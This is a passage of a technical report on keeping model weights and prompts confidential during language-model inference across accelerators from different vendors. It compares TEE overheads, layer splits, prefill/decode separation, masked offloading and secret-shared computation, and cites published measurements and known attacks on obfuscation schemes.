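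There appear to be no independent measurements of confidential mode on AMD's MI455X, Google's TPU 8tx or NVIDIA's Rubin. These systems may lose less performance than Blackwell if TDISP lets them avoid bounce buffers, but they could have other overheads.

The available figures for other companies' accelerators come from research prototypes. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) placed a separate security controller on the PCIe connection to accelerators, including products from NVIDIA, Enflame and Tenstorrent, and measured overheads of 0.05 to 5.67 per cent with language models. Graphcore built experimental TEE support into its own AI chip, and tests on a development board suggested an overhead below 5 per cent. Both results show that protection on other hardware can have a low overhead, but neither is a basis for predicting the overhead on a rack of MI455Xs, where encrypted traffic between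 72 GPUs could add more than the link to the CPU.

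## Dividing a model between unequal accelerators

An owner with accelerators from two vendors can put a full copy of the model on each, split the decryption key between them, split the layers between them, or use one vendor for prefill and the other for decode. Only the layer split keeps some of the weights from an attacker who has broken a TEE that runs the model. But it can waste a lot of capacity, because the faster accelerator has to wait for the slower one.

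### What one broken TEE exposes

The table shows what an attacker could read after breaking one vendor's TEE.

| Division | Weights exposed | Prompts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies on both vendors' hardware | All | Those sent to that vendor |
| Key shares with several vendors, model on one | All if that vendor runs the model, otherwise none | All if that vendor runs the model, otherwise none |
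| Layer split | That vendor's layers | All if it holds the first layers, otherwise perhaps many |
| Prefill on one vendor, decode on the other | All | All |

Key shares protect the weights only in storage, because the vendor that runs the model has to reassemble the key.

If prefill and decode run on different vendors' accelerators, each vendor still needs all the weights, because both phases use every layer. The decode vendor also receives the KV cache, which reveals the prompt. In most current models, the values that the first layer stores for a token depend only on which token it is. An attacker who has the weights can compute those values for the whole vocabulary and match each first-layer entry in the cache to its token.

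A layer split gives each vendor only part of the model. With the earlier illustrative 10 per cent chance of a break at each vendor, giving both vendors a full copy creates a 19 per cent chance of exposing the whole model. A layer split reduces that chance to 1 per cent, with an 18 per cent chance of exposing only one vendor's part.

The value of a partial copy to a thief is uncertain. An attacker who controls the later layers could send prompts as an ordinary customer and record the intermediate values that arrive from the earlier ones. Those records pair each prompt with the missing layers' output, so the attacker could use them to train replacements. This should be easier when fewer layers are missing, and a split that suits the hardware may leave most of the model with one vendor.

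Prompts are harder to protect. The vendor running the first layers receives the prompt and then each generated token, which the model needs before it can generate the next. The vendor running the last layers produces the answer and may also be able to reconstruct the prompt. It can apply the model's output layer to the intermediate values at each prompt position to get a prediction of the next prompt token, and many of these predictions will be right. An attacker who could approximate the missing layers might also test candidate tokens until one reproduced the observed values.

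An owner who trusts one vendor more could run the first and last layers on that vendor's accelerators and only the middle layers on the other's. This keeps the plain text of the prompt and answer off the less trusted accelerators, but data then cross between the two vendors' hardware twice per token.

The split also has to begin in storage. The owner should encrypt each part of the model with a different key, and the key service should release each key only to the vendor assigned to that part. The NVIDIA part needs an Intel or Vera host, so that one flaw in AMD's CPU TEE does not expose every layer.

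### The pace of the slowest stage

In a layer split, each accelerator runs its own share of the model's layers, and the two process different batches of requests at the same time. Every batch must pass through both accelerators, so the slower stage sets the throughput.

Suppose the two accelerators process s₁ and s₂ layers per second and hold n₁ and n₂ layers. The pipeline's throughput, in batches per second, is the smaller of s₁/n₁ and s₂/n₂. Neither accelerator waits for the other when these rates are equal, which requires assigning layers in proportion to speed. The throughput is then (s₁ + s₂)/(n₁ + n₂).

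During decode, speed depends mainly on how fast each accelerator can read its weights. AMD lists the MI455X's peak memory bandwidth as 23.3 terabytes per second. VentureBeat lists about 8 for a Blackwell GPU and about 22 for Rubin. The table applies these figures to a model with 80 equal layers, each assumed to hold 1 gigabyte of weights. Each completed batch adds one token to every request in it.

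| Hardware | Layers on each | Slowest stage | Batches per second | Share of two MI455Xs | Time per token for one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two MI455Xs | 40, 40 | 1.72 ms | 582 | 100% | 3.4 ms |
| MI455X and Blackwell, even | 40, 40 | 5.00 ms | 200 | 34% | 6.7 ms |
| MI455X and Blackwell, balanced | 60, 20 | 2.58 ms | 388 | 67% | 5.1 ms |
| MI455X and Rubin, even | 40, 40 | 1.82 ms | 550 | 94% | 3.5 ms |
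| MI455X and Rubin, balanced | 41, 39 | 1.77 ms | 564 | 97% | 3.5 ms |
| MI455X and three Blackwells | 40, 14, 13, 13 | 1.75 ms | 571 | 98% | 6.7 ms |

In the even split with Blackwell, the MI455X finishes its 40 layers in 1.72 milliseconds and then sits idle for more than 3 milliseconds. The pair is no faster than two Blackwells and is slower than a single MI455X, which could run all 80 layers about 291 times per second.

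Moving 20 layers to the MI455X almost doubles the throughput, to 67 per cent of what two MI455Xs would deliver. No division of layers can do much better, because the two accelerators together have only 67 per cent of the bandwidth of two MI455Xs. However, AMD's hardware now holds three quarters of the weights, so an attacker who breaks AMD's TEE gets 60 layers and has only 20 to replace.

With Rubin, there is almost no conflict between speed and secrecy, because the two accelerators have nearly the same bandwidth. Each vendor can hold about half the model with a 3 per cent loss of speed.

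An owner with older GPUs can split the model evenly by using more of them, instead of accepting a lower speed. Three Blackwells together have slightly more bandwidth than one MI455X, so they can hold half the layers and keep up with it. Throughput is then 98 per cent of that of two MI455Xs, and neither vendor's hardware holds more than half the weights.

The loss also depends on what the owner would otherwise have used. The balanced pair has 94 per cent more throughput than two Blackwells, so an owner who already has Blackwells and can buy only a few MI455Xs gains from mixing them.

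The same division will not balance prefill, which depends on arithmetic speed. At 4 bits per number, xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* lists peaks of about 40 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) for the MI455X and 50 for Rubin, and VentureBeat gives 20 for Blackwell. At those peaks, a 60 to 20 split leaves the Blackwell idle for about a third of prefill. With Rubin, the NVIDIA GPU is idle for about 23 per cent of the time. Vendors may calculate these peaks differently, but an owner still has to choose a split that suits the actual mixture of prompts and answers.

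### Throughput and the delay of one request

The last column of the table differs from the others because one request has to pass through every stage in turn, so its time per token is the sum of the stage times. Adding a second MI455X doubles throughput but leaves this time at 3.4 milliseconds, since the request still passes through 80 layers at the same speed.

The difference is clearest with the three Blackwells, which restore nearly all the throughput, but each token takes 6.7 milliseconds, twice as long as on AMD hardware alone. Tensor parallelism among the three could shorten this time, but the model's dimensions may not divide evenly by three.

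For high throughput, a two-stage pipeline also needs at least two batches in progress, or one stage sits idle. If data take time to travel between the two vendors' accelerators, the pipeline needs more batches to keep both stages busy, and each batch's KV cache takes up memory.

### How much data crosses between vendors

At a boundary between layers, a model passes on one list of numbers for each token. A list of 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 32 kilobytes, so a batch of 64 requests produces about 2.1 megabytes per decode step. A link of 10 gigabytes per second transfers this in about 0.2 milliseconds. The slowest stage in the balanced example takes 2.6 milliseconds, so the transfer can overlap with other work.

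Tensor parallelism across the same boundary would usually need two exchanges in every layer. With 80 layers, that is 160 exchanges per token, or about 5.2 megabytes in each direction between two accelerators. The same batch of 64 would need about 34 milliseconds for communication alone.

The number of exchanges matters as much as their size. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that lets accelerators from different vendors exchange data directly, and estimates that each transfer has a fixed delay of 0.10 to 0.40 milliseconds, regardless of size. In a layer split, each token crosses once and the result returns once, which adds 0.2 to 0.8 milliseconds. Under tensor parallelism, 160 exchanges would add 16 to 64 milliseconds. It is therefore better to use tensor parallelism within each vendor's group of accelerators and a layer split between the groups.

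Splitting prefill from decode sends more data than splitting the model between layers, but only once per request. Suppose the model has 80 layers and each stores keys and values for 8 attention heads of size 128. At 16 bits per number, each prompt token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes to the KV cache, or about 328 kilobytes, which is ten times the data that crosses one layer boundary. A prompt of 32,768 tokens produces about 10.7 gigabytes, which takes about one second to send at 10 gigabytes per second.

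Software can hide most of that second by sending each layer's cache while later layers are still running. After the last layer finishes, only that layer's cache remains to be sent, which takes about 13 milliseconds. But the link is no faster, so it can still carry fewer than one such request per second, however many accelerators are at either end.

Some newer models keep much smaller caches, but *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) argues that even these are too large to transfer for every request over the slower links between clusters. A slow enough transfer cancels the time saved in prefill. Putting both kinds of accelerator in one cluster with fast links avoids this problem but fixes the ratio between them, which may no longer suit the workload when users start sending longer prompts or asking for longer answers.

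### Layer splits in practice

Researchers first tried mixed hardware within one vendor's range. HexGen, from 2023, and the later Helix looked for good ways to place a model's parts on unequal accelerators. HexGen-2 extended the idea in 2025 to running prefill and decode separately, and tested it on four types of NVIDIA GPU (H100, A100, L40 and A6000). Such systems address the difference in speed but do not add vendor diversity.

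The best evidence for splitting a model between NVIDIA and AMD GPUs comes from training. Hu, Jia and colleagues connected a server with eight H200s to one with eight MI325Xs in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026). They put 17 of Llama 8B's layers on the NVIDIA GPUs and 15 on the AMD GPUs, and split Qwen2-7B's layers 16 to 12 in the same order. The mixed system reached 98.2 per cent of the NVIDIA server's throughput for Llama 8B and 94.4 per cent for Qwen2-7B. These figures appear to be per GPU, since the mixed system had twice as many GPUs.

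The results agree well with the slowest-stage calculation. The reported differences imply that the AMD server alone reached about 97 and 92 per cent of NVIDIA's throughput. A perfectly balanced pair would run at the average of the two servers' speeds, or about 99 and 96 per cent of NVIDIA's. Communication and uneven layers therefore reduced the measured throughput by less than two percentage points.

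This was an easy case, because the two GPUs were nearly equal and training uses large batches, which hide delays. Hu and colleagues warn that a poor division can make the mixed system slower than the slower server alone. They also kept data and tensor parallelism within each vendor's server because they could not predict the overhead of extending either across vendors.

Serving a model to users gave much worse results. In *PrismServe*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-14B on accelerators from three Chinese companies, Huawei, Moore Threads and Iluvatar. With eight accelerators and eight simultaneous requests, copies of the model split between two vendors' accelerators generated 91 and 96 tokens per second. This was 41 to 43 per cent of the 223 tokens per second generated by the fastest arrangement that kept each copy within one server.

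Much of that loss came from splitting each copy of the model across two servers rather than from mixing vendors. Throughput fell by 24 to 56 per cent even when both servers came from the same vendor. The Huawei and Moore Threads pair was 19 per cent slower than two Huawei servers, while the Moore Threads and Iluvatar pair was slightly faster than two Iluvatar servers.

The tests also had too few requests to keep every stage of a split model busy. Two split copies shared eight requests, four each. A larger test with 48 accelerators again had four requests per copy, and the cross-vendor split generated 492 tokens per second, compared with 1,103 for copies within one server. These figures are weak evidence of how a split would perform in a busy service where only total throughput matters.

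In a busier test, Zhang and colleagues sent 18 requests per second to the 48 accelerators and counted only answers that averaged no more than 100 milliseconds per token. The cross-vendor split completed about one request per second within that limit, and the same-vendor split completed about four.

Their own system completed all 18 because it avoids communication between different vendors' accelerators. It compresses the model so that two accelerators can hold a complete copy, and sends each request to one copy. Different copies use different compression methods, and a small model predicts which copy will answer best. This kept accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the uncompressed model's. Most of the speed came from keeping each copy in one server, since uncompressed copies arranged that way were only about 10 per cent slower than the full system.

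*High-Throughput LLM inference on Heterogeneous Clusters* (2025), from Huawei, also runs each request on a single copy of the model. Its scheduler, which accounts for the copies' different capacities, raised throughput by 122.5 per cent on one mixed cluster and 33.6 per cent on another.

Running a full copy of the model on each vendor's hardware is the easiest way to get good throughput from mixed accelerators, but it means that a break at any one vendor exposes the whole model to theft.

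### Prefill and decode on different chips

Much of the recent work on mixed hardware separates prefill from decode, because the two phases benefit from different chips. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea at the Chinese company ZTE with GPUs from two unnamed vendors. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used inexpensive Tenstorrent accelerators for prefill and an NVIDIA A100 for decode. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse. The HetCCL paper ran a similar test with an NVIDIA A800 and another vendor's GPU.

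| Study | Hardware | Model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One GPU from each of two vendors | Llama 2 7B | One of the GPUs doing both phases | Throughput 17 and 30% higher |
| Wang and colleagues | A800 and another vendor's GPU | Qwen2-7B | Two A800s | Throughput 33% lower; first token under 30% later |
| Wei and colleagues | Four Tenstorrent p150s for prefill, one A100 for decode | Qwen3, 4B to 32B | Two A100s | 0.5 to 3.2 times as many requests served on time |
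| Park and colleagues | A100s for prefill, Tenstorrent p150as for decode | Llama 3.1 70B | GPUs only | Performance at most 7.9% lower; up to 2.03 times as much per dollar |

The ZTE test compared two GPUs with one, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. A second GPU of the same type, running its own copy of the model, might have nearly doubled the throughput. The test does show that the two phases can run on different vendors' hardware, even when the cache passes through the memory of both CPUs.

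The HetCCL paper attributes the 33 per cent loss in its test to the slower GPU rather than to communication. As evidence, it compares direct transfer with the common method of copying data through the CPUs. Direct transfer cut the wait for the first token by 65 per cent and raised output by 19 per cent.

The two Tenstorrent experiments reached different conclusions about which phase suits the chip, but their measurements are compatible because they used different numbers of chips. Park and colleagues found that an A100 was 2.5 times as fast as one p150a in prefill but only 1.16 times as fast in decode, so they assigned decode to the p150a. Wei and colleagues compared four p150s with one A100 and found that the four together were about a third faster in prefill for prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens. They priced each p150 at a twelfth of an A100, so a buyer can make up for the chip's lower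 speed by using several.

The benefit depended on model size and prompt length. With the 14-billion-parameter model and 2,048-token prompts, Wei and colleagues' system served 3.2 times as many requests on time as two A100s. With the 4-billion-parameter model and 512-token prompts, it served about half as many as the A100s, because a single A100 could finish prefill faster than the cheaper chips.

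Transferring the cache can also take more time than it saves when prompts are long and answers are short. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled a system with prefill on an A100 and decode on a rack of Groq chips, connected by 25-gigabit Ethernet. Moving the cache added up to 0.21 milliseconds per prompt token, or up to about 2 seconds for a 10,000-token prompt. The faster decode has to save at least that much time over the whole answer to make up for the delay.

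Cloud companies are starting to sell such combinations. Amazon (2026) announced in March that its Bedrock service would use Trainium for prefill and the Cerebras CS-3 for decode. According to Cerebras, Trainium computes the KV cache and sends it over Amazon's own network, and the combination generates thousands of tokens per second instead of hundreds. Sacra's *Paired Engines for Prefill and Decode* reports that AMD and Cerebras agreed in July to pair Helios with Cerebras hardware in the same way. These products may be faster than one vendor's hardware, but they are no better at keeping weights secret, because a failure at either vendor could expose every weight. Trainium also has no TEE of its own.

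### Incompatible formats, kernels and libraries

Two accelerators that run the same model may be unable to use each other's data. Tenstorrent's chips store the KV cache in 32-by-32 tiles, using an 8-bit format in which each block of numbers shares one exponent. The A100's decode software reads the cache as separate 16-bit numbers arranged in rows. The two also order the parts of each attention key differently.

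Wei and colleagues send the 8-bit cache unchanged and convert it inside the attention program as the program reads it. Converting the cache before sending it would double the traffic, and converting it in a separate step on arrival would use memory bandwidth that decode needs. Rebuilding one request's cache their way takes about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 72 for a simple conversion. The work runs on circuits that are mostly idle during decode, so decode throughput stays within 1 per cent of normal. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was close to that of the full 16-bit model.

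Park and colleagues handle layout during the transfer. They group the data on the GPU by the memory channel of the Tenstorrent chip that will hold it, then send each group straight to a buffer on that channel, so the cache arrives ready to use. For 2.5 gigabytes of data, this was 25 times as fast as a simple copy through the CPUs.

A layer split avoids most of these problems. The owner can convert each vendor's layers once, before loading them, and each accelerator keeps its own KV cache in its own format. Only the intermediate values pass between the accelerators, and both can handle them as ordinary 16-bit numbers.

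AMD is also moving closer to NVIDIA's formats. The MI455X can apply one scaling factor to 16 four-bit numbers instead of 32, and the factor can be a fraction. xpu.pub notes that this matches NVIDIA's approach, as does running threads in groups of 32. These similarities should make it easier to port kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, but they must still be compiled and tuned separately for AMD and NVIDIA hardware.

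Communication is a separate obstacle because NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, NCCL, cannot communicate with AMD's equivalent, RCCL. The two offer programmers similar commands, but each runs its own code on its vendor's GPUs and relies on that vendor's links. General libraries such as Gloo work with both vendors' GPUs but copy all data through CPU memory.

HetCCL relies on network cards that support remote direct memory access (RDMA), usually the one thing that servers from different vendors have in common. The CPUs set up and control each transfer, while the cards read and write accelerator memory directly. Between accelerators from the same vendor, HetCCL calls that vendor's own library. In tests with four vendors, operations that only gather data reached 86 to 98 per cent of the slower vendor's normal bandwidth, while all-reduce, which also sums the data, reached at most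 71 per cent.

Hardware differences can also affect performance even when the commands are similar. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta found RCCL on AMD's MI350X half as fast as NCCL. One cause was a protocol that wrote 128 bytes at a time, although AMD's GPUs handle memory in 64-byte units. Meta replaced the protocol and made other changes, which together brought RCCL within 10 to 15 per cent of NCCL. Hu and colleagues found that their mixed training runs often froze until they had done extensive debugging.

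All this software adds to what a model owner must trust. HetCCL has about 30,000 lines of code and handles unencrypted data. In a confidential deployment, it would run inside the security boundary on both sides, so one mistake in it could undo the benefit of using two vendors.

### Confidential mode at both ends

None of these experiments is reported to have used confidential mode at both ends, and most of the hardware could not have supported it. The A100 and A800 predate NVIDIA's full support for confidential mode, and the MI325X has no TEE. AMD launched its first Instinct GPU with a TEE in July 2026, so a fully confidential split between NVIDIA and AMD GPUs has been possible for a few months at most.

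The best results above also depend on the network card accessing GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on NVIDIA GPUs, so the data would have to go through the CPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid add that confidential virtual machines on their system cannot use pinned memory, which is CPU memory that stays in one place so that devices can read it quickly. Wei and colleagues' transfers rely on pinned memory.

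Park and colleagues found that, even without encryption, copying through the CPUs took 1.8 to 5.3 times as long as direct transfer between GPUs. At the 3 gigabytes per second that an earlier study measured between confidential Hopper servers, the 10.7-gigabyte cache would take about 3.6 seconds to transfer. Asad and Grunseid expect confidential mode to make it harder to separate prefill from decode, but they did not measure the effect.

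A layer split should slow down less because it sends little data. Wang and colleagues estimated Gloo's fixed delay at 1.73 milliseconds per transfer, which roughly indicates how long the detour would take without encryption. In the balanced MI455X and Blackwell example, sending a batch across and returning the result would add about 3.5 milliseconds, raising the time per token from 5.1 to about 8.5 milliseconds. With two batches in progress, throughput would fall from 388 to about 234 batches per second. With four, it could return to 388 if the transfers overlap with computation and the memory can hold the extra caches.

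These estimates leave out the time to encrypt the network traffic and any slowdown inside each vendor's system. The owner would also have to build a secure connection between the two sides. Software in each confidential virtual machine would check the other machine's attestation before sending anything. This check requires both vendors' root certificates and approved measurements, which AMD has not yet published for the MI455X.

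TDISP could remove the detour if it admitted both the GPU and the network card to the confidential virtual machine. The card could then read GPU memory directly, as it does in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a future possibility because the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet available for their system.

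## Computing on masked or secret-shared data

In every arrangement described so far, each accelerator works on readable weights and prompts, so the owner has to trust that accelerator's TEE with at least part of the data. Two methods remove that need. In masked offloading, a TEE on the CPU disguises the data with random numbers before an accelerator multiplies them. In secret-shared inference, two vendors' accelerators each hold random-looking pieces of the weights and prompts and compute an answer without combining them. Masked offloading works with any accelerator, even one without a TEE, but its basic form protects only prompts. Secret sharing can also protect the weights, but current systems take hundreds of times as long as ordinary inference.

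### Masking the activations

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) introduced masked offloading for neural networks. Suppose x is a list of activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, and W is a layer's weight matrix. The TEE chooses a random mask r and calculates rW in advance. When a prompt arrives, the TEE sends x + r to the GPU, which returns (x + r)W. This equals xW + rW, so the TEE subtracts rW to get xW.

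For example, let x be (2, 3) and let W have the rows (1, 4) and (5, 2). The correct product xW is (17, 14). If the mask r is (7, 4), then rW is (27, 36). The GPU receives x + r, which is (9, 7), and returns (44, 50). Subtracting rW gives (17, 14).

With numbers this small, someone watching the GPU could guess roughly what the originals were. Slalom prevents this by rounding values to integers and doing the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that numbers wrap around and every masked value is equally likely. Each mask can be used only once, because someone who saw two inputs with the same mask could compute the difference between them.

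The TEE can also check the GPU's answer with little computation. It picks a secret random vector s and calculates Ws in advance. If s is (1, 2), Ws is (9, 9). Multiplying x by Ws gives 45, and so does multiplying the recovered answer (17, 14) by s. If the entries of s come from a large enough range, a wrong answer will almost certainly fail this test.

Removing the mask by subtraction works only for linear steps such as matrix multiplication, so the TEE has to compute the activation functions itself. Activation functions were a small part of the computation in the image-recognition networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested, about 1.5 per cent in one of them. With masking, throughput was 4 to 11 times that of running the whole network inside Intel's SGX.

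Language models gain less. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between an Intel TDX virtual machine and an ordinary GPU. Inference with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took on average 8.4 times as long as on the GPU alone, compared with 14 times as long when run entirely inside TDX. The masks were necessary because an attack on unmasked activations reconstructed prompts with almost 80 per cent accuracy.

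Slalom's rounding also changes a language model's answers. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues applied it with 8-bit numbers, none of 100 answers matched the normal ones exactly, although the meaning stayed close. Their own system keeps the model's floating-point numbers and masks them with random noise. More noise hides the data better but leaves larger rounding errors after it is subtracted. With a moderate amount of noise, 84 of the 100 answers matched exactly, compared with 10 at the strongest setting.

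This noise's privacy guarantee is also limited, because it covers only one masked multiplication and each pass through the model has 169. Enough noise to cover them all would be overwhelming, so the case for privacy depends partly on the researchers' own attack on the masked data having failed.

### Disguising the weights

The GPU holds readable weights in both systems, so the basic method suits an open-weight model, or a company that trusts the GPU's operator with its weights but not with its users' prompts.

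Masking the weights is much harder. If the TEE gave the GPU W + R, where R is a random matrix, the GPU would return xW + xR and the TEE would have to subtract xR. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that calculating xR takes the TEE as much computation as calculating xW, so using the GPU saves it no work. The TEE also can't compute xR in advance, because x depends on the prompt.

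Designers have therefore looked for protection with less overhead. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in an SGX enclave and sends the remaining multiplications to the GPU, which leaves more work for the CPU. Other schemes shuffle the columns of the weight matrix, multiply them by secret factors, or add a mask with a simple structure that is easy to subtract. Most of this research concerns models on customers' own devices, where the customer may try to steal the model, but an untrusted cloud operator would have similar access to the GPU.

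Researchers have broken many of these disguises. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 attack, ArrowMatch, which exploited the fact that shuffling and scaling leave the direction of each column unchanged. The inventors of ArrowMatch also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions by adding different multiples of one secret vector. Liu and colleagues estimated that vector from the disguised weights and removed it. Their reconstructed classification models agreed with the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of inputs.

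Using 512 secret vectors instead of one increased the TEE's workload and cut the agreement to 48 per cent in one test, but the attack still recovered almost the entire column order. Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness in ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes. They propose stronger disguises but do not claim that these are secure in general.

These attacks rely on the owner having fine-tuned a public model, so they may not work against a model trained from scratch. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that needs no public model. It targets systems that save time by storing a few random masks, ten in the paper's example, and combining them to make each new mask. All the masks then lie in a ten-dimensional space, although each contains thousands of numbers. An attacker who collects slightly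 more than ten masks can calculate a filter that cancels every mask the system will produce. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

### Why the CPU becomes the bottleneck

Systems reuse masks because each fresh mask r requires calculating rW, which takes as many multiplications as calculating xW. Masked offloading therefore moves the CPU's work to a time when no user is waiting, without reducing the total arithmetic. Tramèr and Boneh considered this practical when requests arrive irregularly. A service that is busy all day has little idle time to prepare masks, although it can prepare many in one pass through the weights.

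Saini and colleagues measured the delay when the CPU has to make masks on demand. With a 128-token prompt, their test system took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with reused ones, which their attack breaks. Their code used a single CPU thread, so a better implementation would be faster.

Fresh masks also take up storage space. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, two of the largest multiplications in each of the 28 layers each turn 3,072 numbers into 8,192. At 32 bits per number, the masks and corrections for these multiplications alone take up about 2.5 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for an 800-token answer.

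Attention also adds traffic between the GPU and the TEE. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) identifies two causes: during prefill, the amount of data transferred grows with the square of the prompt's length, and during decode, parts of the KV cache cross repeatedly. A prompt of 32,768 tokens produces about 540 million attention scores per head in each layer, or 1.1 gigabytes at 16 bits. If the TEE computes the softmax, which turns scores into proportions, the GPU has to send all of these scores to the CPU.

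Masked offloading lets an owner run private prompts on an AMD MI355X or an older TPU without attestation from the accelerator. But the CPU's TEE is then the only protection, so the prompts are exposed to physical attacks like those of 2025.

### Multiplying with secret shares

Secret sharing can protect the weights from both vendors. The owner writes the weight matrix as W = W₁ + W₂, where W₁ is random, and puts W₁ on one vendor's hardware and W₂ on the other's. A weight of 5 might become 12 and −7. As in Slalom, the numbers wrap around, so neither piece alone reveals anything about the weight.

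If both sides know the input X, multiplication is easy. Each side multiplies X by its own share of the weights, and the two results add up to the answer, because XW = XW₁ + XW₂. But splitting only the weights into shares would not protect them for long. An attacker on either side who saw enough of a layer's inputs and combined outputs could solve for its weights as simultaneous equations. The activations therefore have to stay in shares too.

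With X = X₁ + X₂, the product has four terms: X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + X₁W₂ + X₂W₁. Each side can calculate one of the first two on its own. The last two are cross terms, which combine a share from each side.

The standard solution, which *SecureRouter* (2026) also uses, is a Beaver triple. This consists of two random matrices, A and B, and their product C, all prepared in advance and split into shares. The two sides exchange their shares of E = X − A and F = W − B, so both learn E and F. These reveal nothing about X or W as long as A and B stay secret. The product is then

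XW = EF + EB + AF + C.

Each side uses its shares of A, B and C to calculate its part of the last three terms, and one side adds EF. For example, to multiply 3 by 5 with the triple 4, 2 and 8, the two sides learn that E is −1 and F is 3. The four terms are −3, −2, 12 and 8, which add up to 15.

The two sides exchange E and F in one round of messages. Since the weights don't change, they can exchange F once, when they load the model. Every new input still needs a fresh A and C and another exchange of E.

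### Why attention and activation functions cost so much

Attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the resulting proportions by values. All of these depend on the prompt, so both factors in each multiplication are secret and new for each prompt.

Non-linear steps are harder because they involve comparisons. A side that holds 12 cannot tell whether the total is positive, because the other side could hold −7, for a total of 5, or −14, for a total of −2. Softmax needs the largest of many scores, an exponential for each and a division. Multiplication also creates extra work, because the shares represent fractions as scaled integers and the two sides have to rescale the product.

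*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses function secret sharing, in which keys prepared in advance let each side calculate its share of a comparison's result from a masked number. The software replaces each activation function with a set of simple polynomials and uses the keys, each of which works only once, to select the right polynomial secretly.

The FuseFSS tests used BERT-base, a small language model with 12 layers. Softmax, normalisation, rescaling and the activation function together took 56 per cent of the computing and communication time in Sigma, an earlier system, and 42 per cent in FuseFSS. For 128 tokens, each side still sent 0.89 gigabytes, or about 7 megabytes per token. That is more than 200 times the 32 kilobytes that crossed the layer boundary in the earlier example, which used a far larger model.

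### The slower side sets the pace

Unlike a layer split, secret sharing doesn't let the owner shift work to the faster accelerator. W₁ and W₂ each have the same dimensions as W, so each side must multiply full-sized matrices for every layer. Each share usually takes more memory than the original weights because it needs wider numbers than the 4 or 8 bits of a compressed model.

Both sides also have to finish each round before either can go on. The total computing time is therefore the sum of the slower side's time in each round, which can exceed either side's total. Suppose one GPU takes 2 milliseconds for a multiplication and 1 for the comparison that follows, while the other takes 1 and 2. Each needs 3 milliseconds alone, but together they need 4.

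Ma and colleagues estimate total time as the sum of computing time, data transfer time, and the number of rounds multiplied by the link's round-trip delay. Their results for two sizes of BERT imply about 93 rounds per layer. At that rate, a 32-layer model would need 2,976 rounds for each token it generates.

The table assumes 5 seconds of computing per token for two equal GPUs and 10 seconds if one is half as fast. It leaves out the time to send the data. Ma and colleagues use a delay of 0.5 milliseconds for local networks and 4 milliseconds for wide-area networks, and *LRD-MPC* (2026) gives 35 milliseconds as the average delay between northern and southern cities in the United States.

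| Round-trip delay | Waiting for messages | Equal GPUs | One GPU half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ms | 0.15 s | 5.1 s | 10.1 s |
| 0.5 ms | 1.5 s | 6.5 s | 11.5 s |
| 4 ms | 11.9 s | 16.9 s | 21.9 s |
| 35 ms | 104 s | 109 s | 114 s |

When the two sides are close together, using a GPU that is half as fast on one side nearly doubles the time per token. The faster GPU's extra speed is wasted, and the owner can only fix this by adding more accelerators to the slower side. Over long distances, the difference between the GPUs hardly matters because both spend most of their time waiting. Working on several batches at once would fill some of that time and raise throughput, but each user would still wait as long.

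Confidential mode would lengthen every round, because messages have to leave the GPU through the CPU. If each round took the 1.73 milliseconds estimated earlier for a transfer through the CPUs, 2,976 rounds would take 5.1 seconds.

### Measured speeds

The FuseFSS tests include some of the fastest published results for secret-shared language models. Each of the two parties had one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The table shows the time for one pass through the model, which produces one new token after a prompt of the given length.

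| Model | Prompt | Time for one pass | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 tokens | 5.6 s | 69 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 tokens | 8.9 s | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 tokens | 6.2 s | 83 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB |

Preparing the keys took another 4 to 7 seconds per pass. The link between the two GPUs appears to have been much faster than an ordinary network. For BERT-base, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds on their own equipment but projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 over a wide-area one. Their system treats the weights as public by default, so hiding them too could add overhead.

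They did not report the speed of decoding with a KV cache. Extending the trend from the two shortest LLaMA-7B prompts suggests that each additional token would take about 4.7 seconds and 49 gigabytes of keys. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take 78 minutes and use 49 terabytes of keys.

By comparison, a 9-billion-parameter model on a B200 took 6.8 milliseconds per token for each user in confidential mode, even with unpatched software. Secret sharing is about 700 times slower, though part of the gap comes from the B200's faster memory. A 7-billion-parameter model running inside Intel's TDX without any GPU took less than 200 milliseconds per token, and secret sharing is more than 20 times slower than that.

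A faster network would close only part of this gap. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that the secret-sharing arithmetic alone made small neural networks 50 to 200 times slower in tests on a laptop with a single party and no network traffic. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that TEEs are currently the only pragmatic way to protect language-model inference.

### What a TEE on each side makes cheaper

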